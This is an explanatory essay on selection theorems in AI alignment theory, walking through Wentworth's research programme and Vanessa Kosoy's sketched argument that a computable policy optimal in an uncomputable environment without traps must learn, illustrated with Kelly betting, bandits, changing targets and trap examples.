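# Selection theorems for learning: why success in a complex environment should require an agent that learns

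## What a selection theorem is, and what counts as learning

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the kind of agent that a selection process tends to produce. The process might be natural selection, which keeps the organisms that reproduce, or the training of a neural network, which keeps the settings that score well on a task. Both reward performance, regardless of how it comes about. For example, one animal might avoid a poisonous berry because the aversion is genetic, and another because it once ate one and got sick. If the two leave equally many young, natural selection will not favour one over the other. The question is therefore when selection for performance will produce an agent that learns, rather than one with the right behaviour built in.

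Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want), has sketched a theorem that would settle part of this. It would show, roughly, that selecting for performance reliably produces an agent that learns, if the environment is complicated enough and the agent can recover from its mistakes there. The sketch is only a few paragraphs long. Its aim comes from a research programme that John Wentworth launched in 2021, and its definition of learning comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn from reward.

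### Wentworth's programme

*Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem as a result about which "agent type signatures" a process will select for in some broad class of environments. A type signature specifies what kinds of objects make up an agent, such as its goals and its model of the world. People describe many systems as agents with goals and a world model, but Wentworth pointed out that nobody has settled what kind of object either one is.

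In programming, the type signature of a function specifies what kind of thing goes in and what kind of thing comes out. For an agent, Wentworth meant the answer to three questions:

- Representation: what data structure stands for the agent? A utility function plus a probability distribution is the usual choice.
- Interfaces: what passes between the agent's parts, and between the agent and its environment?
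- Embedding: how does this abstract description relate to the physical system underneath?

The bacterium *E. coli* is a concrete example of the embedding question. In the May 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described how it finds sugar. The cell keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, but if the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Phosphate groups on a molecule at the cell's surface record the trend. Biologists talk about the cell as gathering information and pursuing a goal, but their models of it are systems of chemical equations with no "goal" or "information" in them. In terms of the type signature, the representation could be a single number for whether sugar is rising or falling, the interface is sugar in and swimming or tumbling out, and the embedding is the claim that the phosphate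 groups are that number.

A selection theorem usually assumes some of the signature and derives the rest. It need not mention selection. johnswentworth allows a theorem that describes only the optima, the best-performing agents, and leaves the reader to add that selection will tend to find them. One of his examples concerns agents with internal state, whose past affects their present preferences. It shows that any strategy lacking a certain form does worse than some other strategy, and "all else equal" one expects the better one to win out.

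The added premise can be false. Evolution gets stuck, and so does gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction improves the score. Kosoy's argument depends on the same premise. Kosoy starts from an already optimal policy and asks what it must be like, without modeling the process that found it.

### A worked case: the Kelly criterion

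Selection is easiest to see at work in the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets. A bettor faces a long series of independent even-money bets and wins each with probability $p = 0.6$. Each time the bettor stakes a fixed fraction $f$ of current wealth, so a win multiplies wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. Because the effects multiply, the useful quantity to track is the logarithm of wealth. Its average growth per bet is

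$$g(f) = p\,\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\,\ln(1-f).$$

The derivative is zero at $f = 2p-1$, which here means staking 20%. Log wealth grows by about 0.020 a bet at that stake, but shrinks by about 0.002 a bet at a stake of 40%, even though every bet is favourable.

Suppose two bettors start with £1 each and bet at even odds on the same thousand coin flips, each with a 60% chance of winning. One stakes 20% of their wealth on every flip and the other stakes 40%. If 600 of the flips win, the 20% bettor finishes with about £556 million and the 40% bettor with about nine pence. The 40% bettor still has the higher *expected* wealth, which grows at 8% a bet against 4%, but nearly all of that expectation comes from rare, extremely lucky runs. The 40% bettor finishes ahead only if more than 65% of the flips win. The chance of that is about one in eight for 100 flips and less than one in two thousand for 1,000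 flips. In the long run, the 20% bettor holds nearly all the wealth with probability 1.

If winnings are left to accumulate in a betting market, bettors who act as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth will eventually hold almost all the money. Bettors with other goals will still be there, but with very little. This result doesn't depend on showing that maximising expected log wealth is a rational goal.

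This type signature is thin. The representation is a probability distribution over the outcomes of bets, the inputs are results and the outputs are stakes. The embedding is purely behavioural, so it implies nothing about what goes on in a bettor's head. A bettor who has studied a thousand flips, estimated $p$ and worked out $2p-1$ earns exactly as much as one who always stakes 20% on heads without knowing why, so selection on this coin cannot separate the two. In this example, learning gives an advantage only when the coin changes. If the new coin favours tails by the same margin, the bettor who always backs heads loses about 0.061 of log wealth per bet on average, while the one who keeps estimating will notice, switch to tails and return to gaining 0.020.

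*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the same kind of growth argument to AI systems. It describes a population of copies of one AI agent, such as the deployed instances of a model family, in which each copy chooses between completing its assigned task and following a rule of conduct. The paper uses an evolutionary model from Brennan and Lo, in which selection favours whatever behaviour maximises the population's long-run growth, to derive what the copies should do when people reward one action more often than the other.

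The coherence theorems, a family of results about agents that accept and refuse bets, are better known than Kelly's result. They show that if no other strategy does at least as well as the agent's in every case and better in some, the agent behaves as though it maximised expected utility under some utility function and probability distribution.

### How the programme fared

Reviewers on LessWrong liked the idea but had doubts about its execution. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, called it one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to systems built by machine learning. DragonGod, in the longest review of the johnswentworth post, hoped it would lead to safety guarantees as general as the results complexity theory proves about algorithms. For example, any procedure that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs on the order of $n \log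 n$ comparisons in the worst case, on any hardware and in any programming language.

DragonGod's first complaint was about the coherence theorems, the programme's leading example. They assume that an agent's preferences never change, don't depend on how the agent reached its present situation, and rank every pair of options. People violate all three assumptions, and so do financial markets. The theorems imply that a market should be an expected-utility maximiser if no one can extract free money from it, but a market can meet that condition without being one. Wentworth explained on AXRP that the rate at which a market will swap Apple shares for Google shares depends on which traders got rich along the way, so two markets holding identical shares can offer different terms. He agreed that the existing theorems have "major problems in their implicit assumptions" and took that as a reason to find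 better theorems.

DragonGod went further in the second complaint and doubted that "agent" is the right category at all. A language model trained only to predict text is powerful but does not look much like an agent in the traditional sense. One can describe a pocket calculator as an agent in an environment, but the description adds nothing. The review proposed theorems about "artifacts", meaning anything an optimisation process produces. This objection has less force against Kosoy's argument than against the coherence theorems, because her argument is about the selection of policies. Any rule for choosing an action from past observations counts as a policy, including the calculator's. Whether such a rule counts as learning is a separate question that the argument has to settle.

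About two years after the post appeared, Thomas Kwa commented on it that he had not seen much research into selection theorems since, and wondered if the problem was too hard for the field at the time. LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* tag page partly supports his impression. Of its twenty posts, thirteen date from 2021 and 2022, one from 2023, and six from later years. Four of those six explain theorems proved elsewhere.

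The activity has since moved elsewhere. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) cites Wentworth's programme and proves a series of quantitative theorems showing that an agent with low average regret over suitable families of prediction tasks must carry certain predictive information in its internal state. The paper builds on work from 2024 and 2025 by Richens and colleagues on recovering a model of the world from an agent's behaviour. Kwa's verdict was fair when he gave it but is now out of date. However, these newer results, like Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem about agents that must store information before they know how they will need it, concern what an agent has to represent. Kosoy's sketch is instead meant to show that the agent is a learner, which requires a definition of learning.

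### Environments, policies and regret

Fix a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. At each step $n$ the agent takes an action $a_n$ and receives an observation $o_n$. An environment $\mu$ is a rule giving the probability of each next observation, given all past actions and observations:

$$\mu(o_n \mid a_0 o_0\, a_1 o_1 \dots a_{n-1} o_{n-1}\, a_n).$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps the history so far to the agent's next action, or to a probability distribution over possible actions. The environment need not be simple, repeat itself or have a state that the agent can see.

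At each step the agent also collects a reward $r_n$ between 0 and 1, which depends on the history. To add up rewards over an endless future, the theory shrinks later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, writes the total as

$$U_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n r_n .$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ keeps the total between 0 and 1 whatever the discount. The first hundred steps carry 63% of the weight when $\gamma = 0.99$, but only 1% when $\gamma = 0.9999$. In the slow-discount limit, where $\gamma$ tends to 1, any finite stretch of early mistakes stops affecting the total.

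Regret is the reward that the best policy for an environment would earn, minus what the given policy earns there:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu^\pi(\gamma) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}[U_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}[U_\gamma].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}$ is the average over everything that could happen when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\mu$. The comparison is harsh because the best policy for $\mu$ may have all the facts about $\mu$ built in from the start, while a learner has to find them out. Kosoy notes that regret gives a formal meaning to "the agent learns the environment", namely that the total reward lost must grow more slowly than the length of time the agent plans for. Since regret is defined here with a factor of $(1-\gamma)$, this means that regret tends to zero in the slow-discount limit.

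Low regret in one environment is no evidence of learning, for the reason that the tattooed bettor showed. A hard-coded policy, one that stores the right actions in its description, has zero regret in the environment it was made for. The standard remedy is to ask for low regret in many environments at once. A set $H$ of environments is a learnable class if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, such that

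$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathrm{Reg}_\mu^{\pi_\gamma}(\gamma) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \mu \in H.$$

This is the definition in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a 2023 explainer that compares the standard theory with Kosoy's theory for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. The policies may depend on $\gamma$ but not on $\mu$, because the agent isn't told which member of the class it is in.

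For example, a policy can satisfy this when choosing between two slot machines. In one environment, machine A pays out 1 with probability 0.6 and machine B with probability 0.4. In the other, the probabilities are swapped. "Always play A" has regret 0 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, for every $\gamma$. Another policy plays each machine a hundred times and then sticks with whichever paid more. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the hundred plays on the worse machine add at most 0.002 to its regret. The chance of ending up on the wrong machine is about 0.2%, which adds another 0.0004. Its regret is therefore about 0.0024 in both environments. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the policy can use longer trials, and both terms go to zero.

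Environments like these, where the odds depend only on the current action, are called "bandits". *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that any class of bandits is learnable, using a policy that mostly plays the action with the best average so far and occasionally tries the others, less often as time goes on. Much wider classes are also learnable. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, from 2006, gives a condition under which one policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every member of a countable class. The condition covers some environments that no model with finitely many states can reproduce. Other classes are not learnable because they contain traps, which are actions whose bad consequences can never be undone.

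Kosoy's sketched argument uses "learning" in this behavioural sense. An agent learns if its policy has low regret across a class of environments, regardless of what happens inside the agent. Some learners will keep explicit hypotheses and revise them by Bayes' rule, but others may not. If a countable class is learnable, then the policies that do best on average under any prior giving every member some weight will learn it.

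This standard is generous, maybe too generous. An idealised version of the bacterium that always reaches the sugar eventually and then stays there has vanishing regret in every environment, even if the sugar is in a different place in each. By this standard the cell has learned where the sugar is, though it only follows a fixed chemical reflex. One can accept that, since the cell did use its experience to end up in the right place, or take it as a sign that the definition misses something.

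The definition also doesn't constrain what a policy does in environments outside the class. The 2023 explainer gives an example in which one action is always worse than the other. A policy plays the worse action as long as its observations strictly alternate (0, 1, 0, 1), and switches permanently to the better one when the pattern first breaks. In a bandit whose observations are as unpredictable as coin flips, the pattern breaks within a few steps. Even in the least favourable bandit the regret goes to zero, so the policy learns the whole class of bandits. In an environment whose observations always alternate, however, it plays the worse action forever. The explainer remarks that it is hard to see why any sensible training process would produce such a policy, and suggests that selection theorems might provide a proof that it wouldn't.

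### Programs and their lengths

The last piece of equipment is a measure of how complicated a policy or an environment is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it,

$$K(x) = \min\{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity, since a line of code prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are too few short programs to go round: fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The choice of $U$ changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one computer to the other.

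Environments and policies are infinite objects because they have to cover histories of every length. An environment or policy is computable if some finite program can take any history and desired precision and return the probabilities to that precision. Its complexity is the length of the shortest such program, or infinite if there is none.

A random environment can still be computable. If it shows the agent a fresh toss of a fair coin at every step, a trivial program computes it by assigning each outcome probability one half. But if the environment shows an infinite sequence of tosses fixed beforehand, then with probability 1 no program can produce that sequence. Programs are finite strings of bits, so one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, but no such numbering can include every environment. Almost every environment is therefore uncomputable and has infinite complexity, whereas any policy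 that a genome or a file of network weights can specify has finite complexity, provided a computer could simulate the machinery that runs it.

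## From an uncomputable environment to an infinite family of environments

Kosoy's argument starts from a mismatch between a policy with a short description and an environment that no program describes. Suppose the policy does as well as possible in that environment. It can't contain all the environment's details, so either most of them don't affect the reward, or the policy learns the ones that do as it acts.

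Kosoy gave the argument in a single comment on *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, her page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. She calls it a sketch of a "toy model" theorem in algorithmic information theory, the study of program lengths. The comment must date from 2021 or later, since she mentions the programme that johnswentworth launched that year. As of July 2026, nobody had replied to it.

### The premises

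Kosoy considers an environment $\mu$ of infinite Kolmogorov complexity, so no finite program reproduces its probabilities. This is an extreme version of "complex", since even an environment that takes a trillion bits to describe doesn't qualify.

The reward function $r$, on the other hand, takes the actions and observations so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, and it must be computable. Otherwise, $r$ could contain the details that the policy lacks. For example, let $b$ be an infinite sequence of random bits, and consider environments that show the agent one bit per step regardless of what it does. Suppose $r$ returns 1 for action 0 as long as the bits so far match $b$, and returns 1 for action 1 after the first mismatch. Then the policy "always play 0" is optimal in the slow-discount limit if and only if the bits shown are $b$. This policy learns nothing, yet the only one of these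 environments where it is optimal is uncomputable, because $r$ contains $b$.

The last premise is that some computable policy $\pi^*$ is optimal for $\mu$ in the slow-discount limit:

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1}\,(1-\gamma)\left(\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n\Big]\right)=0.$$

In other words, the regret of $\pi^*$ in $\mu$ tends to zero. This is weaker than being optimal, since $\pi^*$ can keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough. But the maximum covers all policies, including uncomputable ones.

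The formula also requires one policy for all values of $\gamma$, whereas the definition of a learnable class allows a different policy for each. This can matter even in a simple environment. Suppose the agent earns nothing until it presses a button, and pressing it at step $k$ earns $(k-1)/k$ at every step from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, pressing at step 100 earns a total of about 0.98, and as $\gamma$ tends to 1 the best possible total tends to 1. But a policy that presses at step $k$ never earns more than $1 - 1/k$, and one that never presses earns nothing, so no single policy is optimal in the limit. The example adapts one from *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006), which used it to show that an agent maximising its average reward over an infinite lifetime may put off acting forever.

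Computability doesn't limit the time or memory that the program for $\pi^*$ uses, so the policy could be far too slow for any brain or machine to run. Kosoy asks whether the argument could include such limits. She thinks it should be possible to restrict the policy to PSPACE, roughly the computations whose memory use grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, but she doesn't see an obvious way to go further.

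### From one environment to infinitely many

If $\mu$ were the only environment in which $\pi^*$ is optimal in this sense, the phrase "the environment in which $\pi^*$ is optimal for $r$ in the slow-discount limit" would specify $\mu$. Written out in full, the phrase consists of a program for $\pi^*$, a program for $r$ and a fixed amount of mathematics, so its length is finite. But Kosoy's premise is that no finite number of bits specifies $\mu$, so $\pi^*$ must be optimal in at least one other environment.

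This step is incomplete because a finite definition doesn't always give a program that computes what it defines. Kosoy wrote in a footnote to this step that a rigorous version would probably have to replace the limit with a particular regret bound.

The same reasoning rules out any finite number of environments. Suppose $\pi^*$ were optimal only in $\mu$ and seven other environments. Any two different environments assign different probabilities to some observation after some finite history, so a finite list of these differences is enough to tell $\mu$ from the other seven. Adding the list to the phrase would again give a finite description of $\mu$. Kosoy argues more briefly that $\mu$ takes infinitely many more bits to specify than $\pi^*$ and $r$ do, so there must be infinitely many environments like it. She adds in another footnote that the family may have to be uncountable, meaning that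 its members can't all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The shared family of a policy is the set of all environments in which the policy meets a given standard of low regret. Here the standard is that regret tends to zero in the slow-discount limit, the same standard used to define a learnable class. The shared family of $\pi^*$ is therefore a learnable class, and $\pi^*$ learns it. Kosoy concludes that $\pi^*$ is a reinforcement learning algorithm for an infinite class of hypotheses.

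This completes the argument under the behavioural definition of learning, although an infinite family of environments can also share a policy that does not depend on its observations. Kosoy asks whether one could also show that $\pi^*$ must be an infra-Bayesian learner, the kind of agent in her theory, whose hypotheses can leave parts of the environment unspecified.

### A worked example: targets that change less and less often

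An endless series of fair coin tosses gives the targets, a sequence of bits $b_1, b_2, b_3, \dots$ Target $b_k$ holds for a block of $k$ steps, so the first hundred blocks last $1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$ steps. At each step the agent plays 0 or 1 and earns a reward of 1 if its action equals the current target. The agent then sees the target.

The reward is computable, since it only requires comparing the last action with the last observation. The environment is uncomputable with probability 1, because a program that computed it could also print the sequence of coin tosses. The best policy has all the targets built in and earns 1 at every step, so a policy's regret is the discounted share of steps on which it gets the target wrong.

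Consider the policy "repeat the last target shown", which plays 0 on the very first step because it has nothing to repeat. If the first four bits are 1, 0, 0, 1, the targets over the first ten steps are

1 | 00 | 000 | 1111

and the policy plays

0 | 10 | 000 | 0111.

It makes mistakes at steps 1, 2 and 7. After the first step of a block it has seen the current target, so it makes at most one mistake per block, and none if the new target is the same as the old one. That gives at most 100 mistakes in the first 5,050 steps and about 50 on average.

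| Blocks completed | Steps | Most mistakes when repeating the last target | Average mistakes when repeating the last target | Average mistakes for a fixed sequence of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 100 | 50 | 2,525 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 250,250 |

After $n$ blocks, the repeating policy has been wrong on at most a fraction

$$\frac{n}{n(n+1)/2} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

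of the steps, which tends to zero. Kosoy's formula uses discounted totals, so one more step is necessary. Let $e_n$ be 1 if the policy is wrong at step $n$ and 0 if it is right, and let $\bar e_n$ be the average of $e_0, \dots, e_n$. Rearranging the sum gives

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n e_n \;=\; (1-\gamma)^2\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}(n+1)\,\gamma^n\,\bar e_n .$$

The left side is the regret, and the right side is a weighted average of the running averages $\bar e_n$. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the weight moves to later steps, where $\bar e_n$ is close to zero, so the regret tends to zero. Even with a mistake in every block, the regret is only about $1.25\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, which is 0.125 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.0125 for $\gamma = 0.9999$. With random targets, the average regret is half that.

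The regret is still substantial at $\gamma = 0.99$ because the early blocks carry so much of the weight. Hutter gives a formula, $\ln 2 / \ln(1/\gamma)$, for the number of first steps that carry half the total weight. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 69 steps, which take the agent only into its twelfth block. For $\gamma = 0.9999$ it is 6,931 steps, which take the agent into block 118, where new targets are rare.

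A policy could instead ignore its observations and play a computable sequence of actions fixed in advance, such as 0 forever, alternating 0s and 1s, or the binary digits of $\sqrt{2}$. Whatever it plays during block $k$, the target for that block is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it makes $k/2$ mistakes there on average. Over the first 5,050 steps, it makes an average of 2,525 mistakes, about fifty times as many as the repeating policy.

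A fixed sequence can do well by chance for a while. The number of mistakes in the first 5,050 steps has a standard deviation of up to 291, with the maximum reached when the sequence never switches within a block. But this variation grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the share of mistakes tends to one half with probability 1. There are only countably many computable sequences, so with probability 1 this holds for all of them at once, and their regret tends to $\tfrac12$ in the slow-discount limit.

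Hutter's paper includes a reward stream that a fixed sequence can produce here. If the targets alternate, starting with 0, an agent that always plays 0 collects one 1, then two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. Its average reward settles at one half. But if $\gamma$ stays fixed, the discounted reward from a given step onwards keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 as that step moves later, because each late run lasts far longer than the agent's planning horizon. Kosoy's formula avoids this by measuring from the first step and letting the horizon grow.

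A fixed sequence still fails if some of the answers are built in. A policy that stores the first hundred targets is perfect for 5,050 steps, but it then does no better than chance unless it starts using its observations. If it then starts repeating the most recent target, storing the hundred bits has prevented only about 50 mistakes, which make no difference in the limit.

The repeating policy makes at most one mistake per block, whatever the coin tosses were. Its regret therefore tends to zero for every infinite sequence of bits, and its shared family includes an environment for each sequence. That makes the family uncountable, which is consistent with Kosoy's guess.

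Some of these environments are computable, and in those a hard-coded policy can compete. Suppose the targets alternate: 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A short program can then play every target correctly from the first step, while the repeating policy makes all 100 of its possible mistakes in the first 5,050 steps. Over any finite period, selection would slightly favour the hard-coded policy, but the two would tie in the limit. With random targets, no program can hold the whole sequence, so it can't be hard-coded. A successful policy must then use what it observes, though here it needs only one bit of memory.

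### Targets that change at every step

Now let each random bit be the target for only one step. Past targets then don't help a program predict the next one. With probability 1, every computable policy is wrong on half the steps in the long run, or about 2,525 of the first 5,050. An agent that remembers every past target therefore earns no more in the long run than one that always plays 0. The best policy still has all the bits built in and earns 1 at every step, so the regret of every computable policy tends to $\tfrac12$ and no $\pi^*$ exists. The theorem then implies nothing about which policies selection will favour.

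This assumes that all the coin tosses happened in advance. If the environment tosses the coin afresh at each step, $\mu$ is computable, so the theorem again implies nothing. The agent can't tell the difference, but even the best policy is now right only half the time, and every policy has zero regret.

Tossing the coin at the start of each block makes the same change to the original example. Repeating the last target is still the best an agent can do, and selection would still favour it over any fixed sequence. But the environment is now computable, so Kosoy's argument doesn't apply. The theorem therefore covers only some of the environments in which learning helps.

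### Traps, and Kosoy's own example

Kosoy states the result for complex environments without traps. Her 2019 paper gives a minimal example of the problem traps cause. In one environment, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 each time, but taking action $b$ even once reduces the reward to zero forever. In the other, the two actions swap roles. No policy can do well in both, because it can find out which environment it is in only by trying an action that may end all reward.

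The sketch allows traps if a finite number of bits can describe all of them. Suppose that in the block example a wrong action on the first step ended all reward. A policy could have $b_1$ built in and repeat the last target from then on. Its regret would still vanish, but only in environments whose first target is the one it stores. If a wrong action at the start of *any* block ended all reward, the repeating policy would survive ten blocks with probability 1/1,024. With probability 1, no computable policy would survive forever, so the last premise would fail. For environments like this, Kosoy asks whether a similar argument could show that $\pi^*$ does best on average under some prior over a large set of environments.

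Kosoy's own example of an environment that meets the premises uses regular decision processes, which *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) studies. In such a process, the next observation can depend on the whole history, but only through a summary that a finite-state machine could keep. For instance, it could depend on whether the agent has opened a door an odd or even number of times. She uses an "infra" version, which can leave some of the probabilities unspecified. She also requires the process to be "communicating", which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

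Kosoy starts from one such process and refines it repeatedly, each time settling something that was open, until in the limit nothing is open. Each refinement involves an arbitrary choice, like another toss of the coin, so most of the resulting environments have infinite complexity. Kosoy claims, without proof, that any algorithm that can learn these finite processes, however many states they have, will serve as $\pi^*$. The block example suggests that the timing of the choices matters, since the repeating policy succeeds when new targets arrive more and more slowly, but no computable policy succeeds when one arrives at every step.

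## When a simple policy can be optimal in an environment it cannot describe

Whether a computable $\pi^*$ exists for an uncomputable environment depends largely on how much reward the agent loses while it learns the details that matter. If the environment has traps, the agent can lose all of it.

### Traps

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example similar to Kosoy's pair of environments, in which one wrong action ends all reward. The first move, A or B, leads either to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step, or to Hell, where it is 0, and the two environments differ in which move leads to Heaven. If the agent plays A with probability $q$, its regret is $1-q$ in the environment where A is the right move and $q$ in the other. These add up to 1 whatever the discount factor, so the regret is at least ½ in one of the two environments.

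Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use a more forgiving standard. At each step they compare what the policy will earn from there with the most any policy could earn from there. An agent in Hell can't do better, so it counts as optimal. They describe this as a flaw that seems unavoidable in theories of learning for environments where some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy's formula compares total rewards from the first step, so it counts all the reward an agent loses by going to Hell.

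As the block example showed, a policy can have a safe route around a trap built in, though this makes the shared family smaller. One stored rule, such as "never step off a ledge", can even cover infinitely many traps. Infinitely many randomly placed traps can be fatal to every computable policy, but Kosoy's requirement that a finite number of bits describe all the traps is still stricter than necessary, because $\pi^*$ needs only one safe route. Suppose that at stage $k$ the agent types a string of $k$ bits, and that one of the $2^k$ possible strings, chosen at random in advance, is deadly. No program can list all the deadly strings, but an agent that always types zeros has about a 29% chance of surviving every stage. If it also has safe strings built in for the first ten stages, the chance rises to 99.9%. With probability 1, the all-zero string is deadly at only finitely many stages, so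 some program that stores safe strings for those stages and types zeros at all others will survive every stage.

When the traps have no finite description, Kosoy asks instead whether $\pi^*$ is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it does best on average under some prior. If the prior gives 90% probability to the environment where A leads to Heaven, playing A is Bayes-optimal, even though it leads to Hell with the other 10% probability.

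As it stands, though, almost any policy passes this test. Suppose each environment in a large class has a twin that behaves identically until the agent first departs from a policy $\pi$, and then gives no reward from then on. Suppose also that the prior puts 99% of each pair's weight on the twin. An agent that has followed $\pi$ so far can't tell which of the pair it is in, so if it departs, its future reward is at most 0.01 on average. This makes $\pi$ Bayes-optimal as long as the expected future reward from following it never falls below 0.01. The question therefore needs some restriction on the prior, such as a rule that simpler environments get more weight.

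Bayes-optimal policies are also hard to find. Kosoy's overview of her research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), notes that when there are traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. This is true even for a small number of deterministic environments. The overview suggests instead that the agent start with a few actions it knows to be safe, explore with them to discover other safe actions, and then explore with the larger set. One would then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only the safe actions it could discover this way.

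### Why mistakes are cheap in some environments

In a bandit, such as a pair of slot machines, pulling the wrong lever loses at most one step's reward and leaves the machines as they were. The agent can therefore keep trying both, as long as it does so less and less often. If it schedules these trials at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise plays the machine with the better average reward, the trials take up only 0.1% of the first million steps.

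The policy is a few lines long and works for any odds. If machine A pays out with a probability whose digits continue at random forever, no program can compute that number to arbitrary precision, so the environment has infinite Kolmogorov complexity and meets Kosoy's condition. But the agent only needs to know which machine is better, which is one bit of information.

Bandits have no memory, but the same reasoning covers many environments that do. In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, but the state is hidden and the agent sees only an observation that depends on it. For example, a robot in a building with several identical rooms can't tell which of them it is in from its current observation alone.

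*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that any class of communicating POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable. The agent can get from any state to any other, so a mistake sets it back by at most the time it needs to recover. If recovery from the worst state takes 200 steps on average, a mistake adds at most 0.02 to the regret at $\gamma = 0.9999$ and 0.0002 at $\gamma = 0.999999$. With infinitely many states, the recovery time may have no upper limit.

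Even if each mistake loses little reward, an agent that has to make an enormous number of them can still have high regret. The 2023 overview gives the example of a password game, in which the agent gets a reward only after typing the right string of bits. A wrong string sends it back to the beginning. With a random 20-bit password, an agent needs about half a million attempts on average, or ten million steps. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ the first 100,000 steps carry more than 99.99% of the weight, so the agent will probably get almost no discounted reward. For any fixed password, the regret vanishes in the slow-discount limit, but the $\gamma$ required for low regret gets closer to 1 with every extra bit.

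According to the same explainer, a countable class of environments is learnable if every finite subset of it is. This works because the policy can differ for each $\gamma$, which Kosoy's premise doesn't allow. Suppose the environments are numbered. For each $n$, once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, some policy has regret below $1/n$ in all of the first $n$ environments. As $\gamma$ rises, the agent can switch to policies that cover more and more of the list, so every environment is eventually covered. Bandits don't require this switching, since the schedule of trials above doesn't depend on $\gamma$.

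The limit on countable classes matters because Kosoy suspects that the shared family must be uncountable. For pure prediction, *When is inductive inference possible* gives an exact condition under a stricter standard than Kosoy's, one that allows only finitely many errors. A class meets this standard if and only if it is a union of countably many smaller classes, each with its own cap on the number of errors. The smaller classes can be uncountable. Kosoy's standard allows infinitely many errors if they become rare enough, so it can admit still larger families, including the one for the block example.

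### How Kosoy builds an uncomputable environment

Kosoy's own example starts from a regular decision process, the kind that Ronca and De Giacomo study, where a finite automaton can track everything in the history that matters. *Regular decision processes* (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2024) describes this as a POMDP whose hidden state is a function of the history, so an agent that knows the automaton can always work out the state. The T-maze is a standard example, which *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) uses. In its usual form, the agent sees a sign at the start of a corridor and, at the far end, must turn the way the sign pointed. An agent that remembers only its last ten observations will have forgotten the sign if it spends eleven steps in the corridor, but an automaton can store the sign's one bit for as long as necessary.

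The "infra" version replaces exact probabilities with sets of allowed ones. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. Another of her examples is the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is zero. It puts no constraint on the odd-numbered bits, so they may be uncomputable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls such a hypothesis a law.

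In this theory, a policy is judged by the reward it is guaranteed under a law. This is the reward it would get against an imagined opponent called Murphy, who knows the policy and always picks the allowed probabilities that give it the least reward. If machine A pays out with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and machine B with one between 0.3 and 0.9, the best guarantee is 0.5, from playing A. A learner can match that guarantee by playing the machine with the better record and occasionally trying the other. Murphy can make B look good for a while, but if B's average then drops below A's, the learner switches back. According to the explainer, Kosoy proved that finite communicating laws, in which the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does, are learnable in this sense.

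Kosoy then refines the law repeatedly. Each refinement divides the states more finely and narrows the probabilities that the previous law allowed. This can lead to an uncomputable environment, as in the example of a numbered corridor. At each step the agent plays 0, 1 or "return". Playing 0 or 1 moves it one place further along. It then sees the bit at that place and gets a reward of 1 if its action matched. "Return" takes it back to the start and gives no reward.

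1. The initial law allows any bit at any place.
2. A coin toss fixes the bit at place 1. The automaton now has to recognise place 1, but the law still allows anything further on.
3. Another toss fixes place 2, then another fixes place 3, and so on. After $n$ refinements the automaton counts the steps since the last return, up to $n$, and treats everything beyond as one state.
4. In the limit, every place has a fixed bit. With probability 1, no program computes the whole sequence.

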